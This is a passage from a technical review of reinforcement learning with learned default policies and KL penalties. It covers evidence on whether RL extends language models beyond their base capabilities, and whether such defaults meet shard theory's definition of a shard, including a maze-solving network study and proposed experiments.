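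Self-distillation can provably increase the base model's preference for one correct answer over another, whereas the best policy under a KL penalty leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. A harder test used graphs in which the routes to one of the two targets had been cut. The self-distilled models solved none of these graphs because they had come to rely on the easy routes. They had done well on graphs like those in training, where this reliance did no harm.

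### Recent evidence on going beyond the base model

Results from 2026 are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, supports the view that training mostly makes a model more reliable. It describes an experiment in which training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop in pass@64 may amount to a single question, since the two scores match 20 and 19 questions out of 30.

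In a broader comparison, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed average pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests. They attribute the lack of progress to GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If every answer fails, each reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. If a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer.

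They remedy this by supplying a few outside examples. In each of three rounds, they find questions that the model solves rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They then train it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these before returning to reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. The table shows some of the individual pass@256 results, in per cent, on AIME, a mathematics competition.

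| Model and test | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With outside examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

Ordinary training produced large gains and large losses that the average hides. An AIME test has only 30 questions, so some of the variation is noise, but Qwen3-8B's gain is hard to attribute to noise. The base versions of all five models left a combined 538 test questions unsolved. After training with outside examples, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base versions had solved. The examples came from a stronger model, so this is better evidence that a stronger model can extend a default than that training on reward alone can move a model beyond it.

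*AuXSpec* (2026) provides the clearest evidence from that year that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its starting version can do. It describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs and had already learned the task from examples. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, from 85.7% to 96.3%. The final model solved 33 problems that the starting version did not, and missed one that the starting version solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting version did with 256.

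The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had little room left to improve. The starting version might therefore solve more of the 33 problems with thousands of attempts. AuXSpec also cites earlier research in which long training helped most where the starting model was weak. Qwen3-8B's gain in the table fits that pattern, but another model with a low starting score on AIME 2024 got slightly worse in the same study.

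Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a way to connect the two sets of results. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the overall probability rises to about 0.17. The model could already perform each step some of the time, but after training it sometimes solves a problem that it almost never solved before.

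One experiment used invented systems of algebra that the models could not have memorised. The models trained only on single operations and were tested on chains of two to five. They solved some problems that their base versions had failed in all 128 attempts. Accuracy on single operations also predicted success on chains, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse because training maximised average reward, which could rise even as performance on one kind of problem fell.

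Wang and colleagues treat failure in 128 attempts as a sign that a model lacks the ability. But a model with a success probability of 0.0024 would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 2,000 attempts more than 99% of the time. Whether its later success counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. By the strict test of support, the model could produce the solution from the start, but a training run that samples eight answers per question would rarely find it until the model improved at the separate steps.

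The language-model evidence is thus consistent with a default that strongly affects what training finds but does not fix its limits. Training with reward can help a model solve problems that were previously beyond it when it can build on partial successes or on successes at easier problems. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show what longer training does for larger ones.

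### Tests that would separate the explanations

The XQCfD experiment removes the penalty at the start of training, when the agent's estimates of Q are still poor. This also changes how the agent explores, and an entropy bonus may take the penalty's place. Removing the penalty late in training would be a cleaner test.

Suppose sweeping earns 1 and lifting earns 0, and the arm has settled into sweeping 23% of the time at α = 1. By then, it has swept often enough to estimate the reward well. The researchers would set α to zero, add no entropy bonus and continue training. If only the penalty was holding the arm back, it should soon sweep almost every time. If it still lifts, something else must be holding it back, perhaps a network that has become slow to change.

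A useful control, based on Nachum's shadow agent, would be a second arm that starts with random weights and learns from the same experience. If the new arm learned to sweep and the old one did not, missing experience could not explain the difference. The test should also include a case where lifting and sweeping earn the same reward. If the arm kept lifting in that case after the penalty was removed, it would not count as resistance to reward, because sweeping would earn no more than lifting.

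Researchers could also observe the agent in states where no action affects any later reward, since the best penalised policy there is the default. A state with no immediate reward does not always qualify, because an empty corridor may still lead to a goal. To find out whether the default has a lasting effect without the penalty, researchers could train two groups of agents on the same task with defaults that differ only in the qualifying states, one favouring lifting and the other tilting. They would then remove the penalty and continue training on the rewarded parts of the task. If the groups still behaved differently in the qualifying states, the defaults would have had a lasting effect on their networks.

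The hardest test for a habit is to reverse the reward that taught it. Suppose an arm has learned to lift for a reward, and sweeping then starts to earn more. With a default that lifts 90% of the time and α = 0.25, sweeping becomes more likely than lifting once its advantage over lifting passes 0.55. The arm should sweep 45% of the time at an advantage of 0.5 and 55% of the time at 0.6.

A second arm should train on the reversed reward from the start, with the same default and the same α. The formula for the best policy has no term for past rewards, so both arms should behave the same once their estimates of Q are accurate. If the first arm still lifted more often after plenty of experience with sweeping, its earlier rewards would have had a lasting effect that neither the default nor the penalty explains.

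## Do learned defaults meet the definition of a shard?

If past rewards kept affecting an agent's choices after the rewards had changed, the agent would have something like a value in the sense of shard theory. A learned default can look like a shard from the outside because it too favours some behaviours over others, but the definition of a shard also covers how an influence formed and what it is directed at.

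### What shard theory claims

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as contextually activated influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement events. In its example, a person's reward system activates when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, which makes them more likely in similar situations.

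Pope and Turner's main example, which *shard theory is it true for humans* retells, is a baby who enjoys juice. At first, reward strengthens the baby's reflex to grab juice that is in front of it. Later, when the baby has a rough model of the room, it happens to turn towards juice that was out of sight. The turn leads to a grab, so reward strengthens both, and the reflex becomes tied to the idea of juice in a particular place.

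Once the baby can plan, its juice shard favours plans that the baby's world model predicts will end in juice. Pope and Turner call this "bidding". A planner combines the bids of all the active shards into one course of action, because a baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither. Pope and Turner think most shards optimise only in the sense that a thermostat does, and they do not regard shards as full agents.

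The wider research programme adds several claims:

- The reward function is a poor description of what a trained agent aims for. In the wording of *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, "training dynamics, not optimization pressures" determine how the agent behaves.
- An agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and much less on the design of its network.
- Designers can learn to shape those values reliably through the choice and timing of rewards, even if no reward function captures everything they want. An agent's failure to pursue the reward itself is therefore not necessarily a problem.
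- Shards that plan ahead gain control over time, partly by keeping the agent away from situations that activate their rivals. A shard for staying healthy might lead someone to avoid the street with the sweet shop.

These claims are more contentious than the definition. One objection is that training on a wide range of tasks may favour agents that pursue reward directly, because fewer goals match the reward in every task. An agent could still have shards even if some of the wider claims were false.

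### Five criteria

The definition and the account of planning give five criteria for a shard:

1. It becomes active in some contexts and not in others.
2. Past reinforcement formed it.
3. It affects choice by adding support for some options, as a bid does.
4. It steers towards something the agent represents, such as juice, and not only towards a movement.
5. It competes with other shards.

In the theory, the fourth criterion is more a tendency than a strict requirement, because a simple reflex can also count as a shard. The table shows how the criteria apply to SPiRL's skill prior, OPAL's skills, and a default policy distilled from reward-trained policies, as in Distral.

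| Criterion | SPiRL's skill prior | OPAL's skills | Distilled default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Yes | Only through whatever selects the skill | Yes, apart from hidden inputs |
| Reinforcement | Only if the recorded agents' rewards count | Only if the recorded agents' rewards count | Yes, usually at one remove |
| Bids | During training | Only in the version with a KL penalty | During training, and in some versions afterwards |
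| Represented outcome | No evidence | Responds to the state, but no evidence of an outcome | Some follow objects, but the decisive test is missing |
| Competition | With the task reward only | With the task reward only, in the version with a penalty | With the task reward only |

Almost any policy can meet the first criterion on a loose reading, since every policy that uses its input behaves differently in different states. That reading would exclude the default policy from which Galashov and colleagues hid all inputs. A skill in OPAL has no effect until the high-level policy or the predictor selects it.

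*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) reads the term more strictly, taking shards to be loosely connected parts of a network that each produce one behaviour that earned reward in the past. Each part becomes more active the more the current state resembles the states where its behaviour was rewarded. The essay contrasts this with a "one-big-circuit" view, in which every reward slightly changes the whole network and no part is separable. It also describes a network that first classifies its situation and then produces a single action, and so might contain competing interpretations of the situation but no competing behaviours.

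SPiRL's prior could work in any of these ways. When its probabilities move from lifting to tilting as the arm changes position, that does not show whether separate parts of the network are responsible.

### Whether copied behaviour counts as reinforced

SPiRL and OPAL learn skills from recordings using loss functions that contain no reward. If reinforcement has to act on the learner itself, their priors fail the second criterion.

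People steering a robot arm lift kettles in ways shaped by their own experience, and a prior fitted to the recordings learns those ways of lifting. One could therefore argue that the rewards of the recorded agents should count. But the prior also learns everything else in the recordings. When Pertsch and colleagues mixed random actions into SPiRL's recordings, the prior learned those too. The recordings also leave out what made the movement worthwhile. An operator may lift the kettle to make tea, but the prior learns only that a lift tends to follow a grasp.

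A similar process appears in some models of habit. *Everything is connected*, which models delusions, describes an agent that keeps a count for each course of action and adds one each time it chooses that action. The counts set the prior probability of choosing the action again. If the agent can lift or sweep and each begins with one count, eight lifts raise the prior for lifting to 9/10. If each begins with 50 counts, eight lifts raise it only to 58/108, or 0.54. The outcome of the lifts makes no difference, so such a habit can become very strong without meeting the reinforcement criterion.

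Selecting the recordings makes the boundary less clear. A basic policy-gradient method changes the policy in the direction

reward × ∇ ln π(a | s)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, this is the same as behavioural cloning on the successes alone. PARROT's training data contained only attempts in which an arm grasped or moved an object, so its prior comes from a process that looks much like reinforcement. The difference is that the successes belonged to scripted controllers, whereas in policy-gradient training they belong to the learner.

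Of the three candidates, a distilled default comes closest to having a history of reinforcement. It copies a policy that learned from reward, so reward shapes it indirectly. In the versions of Distral where each task policy corrects the shared network's output, a change that increases the reward on one task can also alter the shared network directly.

### Whether adding log-probabilities amounts to bidding

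*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* suggests that shards might compete through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. If bᵢ(s, a) is the support that shard i gives to action a in state s, then

π(a | s) = exp[Σ bᵢ(s, a)] / Z(s)

The best policy under a KL penalty has this form, with ln π0(a | s) as one bid and Q(s, a)/α as the other. If the default gives every action the same probability, its bid doesn't affect the choice.

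The resemblance is weaker than the formula suggests, because any policy can be written as a sum of bids. For any function f,

ln π(a | s) = f(s, a) + [ln π(a | s) − f(s, a)]

The two terms on the right could be called shards, though f may not correspond to anything in the agent. To show that bids exist, a researcher has to identify the parts independently and then change one without changing the other. This is possible during training with a KL penalty, because the default is a separate network.

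After training, it is often impossible to identify a learned default's separate contribution to the agent's decisions. SPiRL's prior affects how the high-level policy learns, but the finished agent acts without evaluating the prior, so any remaining influence is in the policy's own weights. In the versions of Distral that add corrections to the shared network's output, however, the shared network contributes to every decision.

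A default also differs from a shard in what it supports. In shard theory, the juice shard supports a plan because the plan leads to juice, so if the usual route were blocked, its support should move to another route. A default supports the action itself. With π0 fixed, lifting gets the same ln π0 in a given state whether or not it still achieves anything, and only Q reflects the change. The default therefore makes something like a bid for actions, but not the bid for plans that Pope and Turner describe.

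### Repeating an action and pursuing an outcome

Psychologists have long studied this difference in animals. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is a response to a situation and meets neither condition.

*A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* describes two ways to tell them apart. In *outcome devaluation*, experimenters let a rat eat its fill of the food used as a reward, then see whether it still works for that food. In *contingency degradation*, they break the connection between the behaviour and its result. Moderately trained rats adapt to both changes, but rats with very long training tend to carry on as before.

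*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes a similar experiment with a simulated agent. The agent learned to leave through a left-hand exit, then the researchers switched its goal to the right-hand exit and looked at its first few trials, before it could learn much from the change. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of earlier training changed their behaviour considerably, and agents with less training were generally more goal-directed.

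If a default does not receive the agent's goal as an input, we can predict the result of this test. Changing the goal does not change the default's inputs, so its output in a given state cannot change until further training. Its design therefore makes it a habit under the psychologists' definition.

Whether a learned default represents the outcomes of its actions is a separate question. SPiRL's decoder replays its actions without feedback, while OPAL's reacts to the state at every step. But reacting to the state does not show that OPAL's decoder chooses actions for their outcomes, because it was trained to predict which action usually follows each state during a given skill. It may keep a simulated ant upright without representing the ant's destination.

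Some distilled defaults respond to objects. For example, the box-pushing default of Tirumala and colleagues found the box from varying starting positions. That could reflect a represented goal or a simple rule for walking towards the box, since both would produce the same behaviour in an open arena.

### A test that blocks the usual action

To separate the two, an experimenter could block the usual action and leave its outcome reachable in another way. With the kettle, the test might run as follows:

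1. In the training data, the arm always moves the kettle to the stove by lifting it. It slides other objects, such as pans, so it has the movements for sliding.
2. In the test scene, a low shelf above the kettle prevents lifting. The path along the counter to the stove is clear.
3. The default controls the arm alone, with no reward and no further training. The experimenter counts how often the kettle reaches the stove.
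4. In a control scene, the shelf is the same but the kettle is already on the stove.

A default that repeats movements should press the kettle up against the shelf. A default that pursues the outcome should slide the kettle in the test scene and leave it alone in the control scene. The control scene is needed because a default might have learned to slide any object that is under a shelf.

With SPiRL, the experimenter should record what the arm does and, as a separate score, which skill the prior favours when it receives a new state after ten steps. The decoder cannot react to the shelf once it has started a lift, but the prior could favour sliding once it has the new state.

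*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if an experiment does not reduce the value of an outcome enough. Failure here could be misread in the same way if the default's input left out the shelf, or if the arm could not slide something as heavy as a kettle, so both would need checking in advance. Success could also be misread, since recordings with many blocked objects could teach the default a rule for getting round them. Using several kinds of obstacle, each with a different way round, would make that explanation less likely.

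### Default policies as a model of human habit

Default policies have a more established link to habit than to shards. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, model the brain as choosing actions near a default policy, with a penalty for departing from it. In their account, the default makes planning easier but also produces habits and other biases.

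The reason it makes planning easier lies in the equation for the value of a state. An ordinary planner takes the best available action at each step, which requires

V(s) = max [r(s, a) + V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. If the rewards move, the planner has to solve this again for every state. With a KL penalty, no discounting and no randomness in the environment, the equation becomes

exp[V(s)/α] = Σ π0(a | s) exp[r(s, a)/α] exp[V(s′)/α]

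The equation no longer contains a maximum and is linear in exp(V/α). An agent can therefore compute once where its default policy tends to lead and reuse the result when its goals change.

Suppose a person's default in a kitchen ends at the fridge with probability 0.6, the sink with 0.3 and the stove with 0.1, with no reward on the way. If the stove now offers a reward of 2 and α = 1, the chance of ending there is

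0.1e² / (0.1e² + 0.9) = 0.45

If the fridge offers the same reward instead, the chance of ending there is 0.92. The person uses the same map for both goals but reaches the familiar destination much more reliably.

Piray and Daw apply the idea to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a colour word is printed. Most people have far more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours. If the default gives the written word with probability 0.9, always answering "blue" when the word "red" appears in blue ink has a divergence of 2.30 from the default. Always answering "red" when the same word appears in red ink has a divergence of 0.11. This fits the finding that people struggle most when the word and the ink disagree.

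Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained a default of this kind instead of choosing one. Their agent has two recurrent networks, one for the policy and one for the default, which receive the same inputs. It maximises

expected reward − λ [L(π0) + L(π | π0)]

L(π0) measures the complexity of the default, and L(π | π0) is the KL divergence of the policy from it. The weights of the default's network are noisy, and training favours more noise, which limits how much information the weights can hold. This limited capacity restricts what the default can learn, as hiding inputs from it does in the method of Galashov and colleagues.

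In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two goals the agent should go to, and one goal came up more often. The default policy learned to ignore the cue, so when the researchers removed the main policy and left the default in control, the agent went to the more frequent goal even when the cue indicated the other one. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex make a similar mistake, often going to familiar places instead of the one they were asked to find.

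The agent also learned the Stroop task. Its policy diverged most from its default when it had to name a colour that conflicted with the word, and the pattern of divergences closely resembled human reaction times on the task. The match is more impressive because the researchers did not fit the model to the human data, but they compared qualitative patterns rather than exact quantities. The simulations show that a default can behave like a habit, but they do not show that the brain contains a default.

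These models support a fairly modest reading of the word "shard". The default in the navigation task favours a destination and can reach it from any starting point. But it was trained on those routes, and it still heads there when the agent's current goal is elsewhere. Only the blocked-route test would show whether it represents the destination as something to reach.

### Competition with other influences

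A default competes with the task reward for influence over the policy, but the task reward is a signal from outside the agent, not another shard. Skills within a prior also compete for probability, but they are options the agent chooses among rather than influences on that choice.

ASPiRe comes closer to meeting the definition, because the state determines how much weight each of its priors gets, much as a context might activate a shard. But people sorted the recordings into behaviours beforehand, whereas according to shard theory the divisions should form during training.

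Shard theory also predicts that some shards will keep the agent out of situations that activate rival shards. Agents with a default policy can behave similarly. When Moskovitz and colleagues gave their agent a choice between two sets of Stroop trials, it preferred the set with fewer conflicts between word and colour.

The KL penalty may explain why an agent avoids states where it would have to keep departing from its default, since the penalty lowers the value of those states. An observer might conclude instead that the default was protecting its own influence, but the penalty is a simpler explanation. To test it, an experimenter could set the penalty's weight, α, to zero and let the agent's value estimates adjust. If the avoidance disappeared, the penalty would explain it.

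### A network with two goals

The most detailed evidence for shards in a trained agent comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised. The paper studies a network with 3.5 million parameters, trained by other researchers, that controls a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes. During training, the network earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze.

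When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes that contained a *decision square*, where the routes to the two places separate. They used three features of each maze to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
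- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the features removed a little over a third of the errors. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was greater. An ideal maze-solver would go by the number of steps and not the straight-line distance, so the effect of straight-line distance suggests that cheese has more influence when it looks close.

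The researchers also had networks trained with the cheese in areas of other sizes. The two trained with the smallest areas, a single square and a two-by-two block, never pursued cheese outside the top-right region. This fits the claim that past reinforcement determines which goals form.

Mini and colleagues examined the network's activations because predictable choices do not show that it has separate parts for separate goals. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the active region followed the cheese's location.

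The researchers then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese. The difference was smaller when averaged over every square of 30 mazes, with action probabilities changing by 1.26% for cheese in random places and 0.88% for cheese in the same place.

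Setting a single activation out of 32,768, at one point in one channel, to a high value often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze and bypass the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

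Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both effects at once, as one might expect if two partly separate influences were at work.

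The researchers point out that subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The 11 channels may therefore hold information about where the cheese is, which any cheese-seeking network needs, while a different part of the network may make the mouse pursue it. This could explain some of the results. The study gives good evidence of reinforcement, dependence on context and a represented object, but weaker evidence that two separate shards place bids.

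### What a matching study of a skill prior would need

A comparable study of a skill prior would start with recordings in which two possible targets always coincide. For example, the operator might always carry the kettle to the stove, which is always at the left end of the counter. Researchers could then move the stove to test whether actions sampled from the prior tend to bring the kettle to the stove or to the left end of the counter.

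The prior should choose the skills in several thousand such scenes, with no task reward and no trained high-level policy. The experimenters could then try to predict from the layout whether the kettle goes to the stove or to the left, and compare their accuracy with that of always guessing the more common result.

The next step would be to find activations that track the stove's position and swap them between scenes, as in the maze study. If the swap changed the prior's preferred skill only when the stove's position differed between the scenes, the prior would be using a representation of the stove. The shelf test would show whether it could use that representation to choose a different movement.

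Researchers could test whether reinforcement is necessary for this kind of internal structure with a comparison that the maze study did not make. They could train one network with reward, record its behaviour, and fit a second network of the same design to the recordings. Both would behave alike in familiar scenes, but only the first would have learned from reward. If the same interventions had the same effects on both, reinforcement would not be necessary for the structure, and excluding copied priors from the definition would look like a choice of terminology.

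Finally, the experimenters would need to examine SPiRL's high-level policy. It starts as a copy of the prior, so they can make the same edits to it before and after it learns a new task. If the edits still worked afterwards, that would suggest the prior's structure had survived in the agent that makes the choices.

### Criticisms of the concept

Critics of shard theory most often complain that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to find one in a network. They have also said that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis, and that it restates what many machine-learning researchers already assumed about neural networks, that they are collections of rules of thumb.

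Several parts of shard theory have clear predecessors. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* likens it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past conditioning, "except this time programming agents for which it is true". The options defined by Sutton, Precup and Singh are also learned behaviours that start in particular situations. Neuroscientists describe the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, as selecting among competing bids for action.

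Another criticism is that shard theory barely explains how simple reflexes become sophisticated shards that plan and negotiate with one another. Explaining how agents emerge from simpler parts was already the hard problem, and critics think the theory reproduces it on a smaller scale.

Turner accepts that this gap is substantial and that the theory needs more precision. He rejects the charge that it adds nothing, because "a set of heuristics" suggests many shallow rules side by side, while shard theory is about how such rules interlock and develop into intelligence. He also argues that informal ideas can lead to testable predictions. Before the maze study, he predicted that the network would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes the corner, and it did. This result supports the theory, though the idea that a network can learn two goals that coincided in training does not depend on shards.

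Evidence on whether networks divide into shard-like parts was mixed in 2022. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* notes that in a well-studied image-recognition network, features at one level depend on many features at the level below, which favours the view that the network is one big circuit. Researchers had found more self-contained circuits in language models, but understood those models less well. The essay identifies almost no such studies of large networks trained by policy gradients, the networks that matter most for the theory.

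Attempts to define shards formally have not settled whether learned defaults qualify. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* treats shards as players whose bidding power depends on the context. It suggests looking for each shard among the activations that are strongest in contexts where the shard should have the most bidding power. A commenter objected that it was unclear how this would test shard theory in reality. The community wiki entry *shard theory* gives only an informal description, in which circuits implement shards and a shard that leads to reinforcement becomes more likely to activate in similar situations.

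A more concrete proposal is to define shards by how training changes a network. Each reinforcement learning update changes many parameters slightly, and similar updates might share a pattern. One would train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each update from a few patterns out of a large set, and call each pattern a shard. Updates that use the same pattern would count as similar reinforcement events.

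The proposal came without experiments, and it faces practical obstacles. An update to a large model contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, so storing enough updates takes a lot of space, and a few patterns may not be enough to rebuild them accurately. Encouragingly, reinforcement learning seems to change only a small share of a language model's parameters.

Under this definition, a prior that SPiRL or OPAL fits to recordings could not contain a shard, however much its behaviour resembled one, because it receives no reinforcement learning updates. A default that only copies a reward-trained policy could not contain one either, although the policy itself could. The shared network in the additive versions of Distral could contain shards, because updates that increase reward change it directly.
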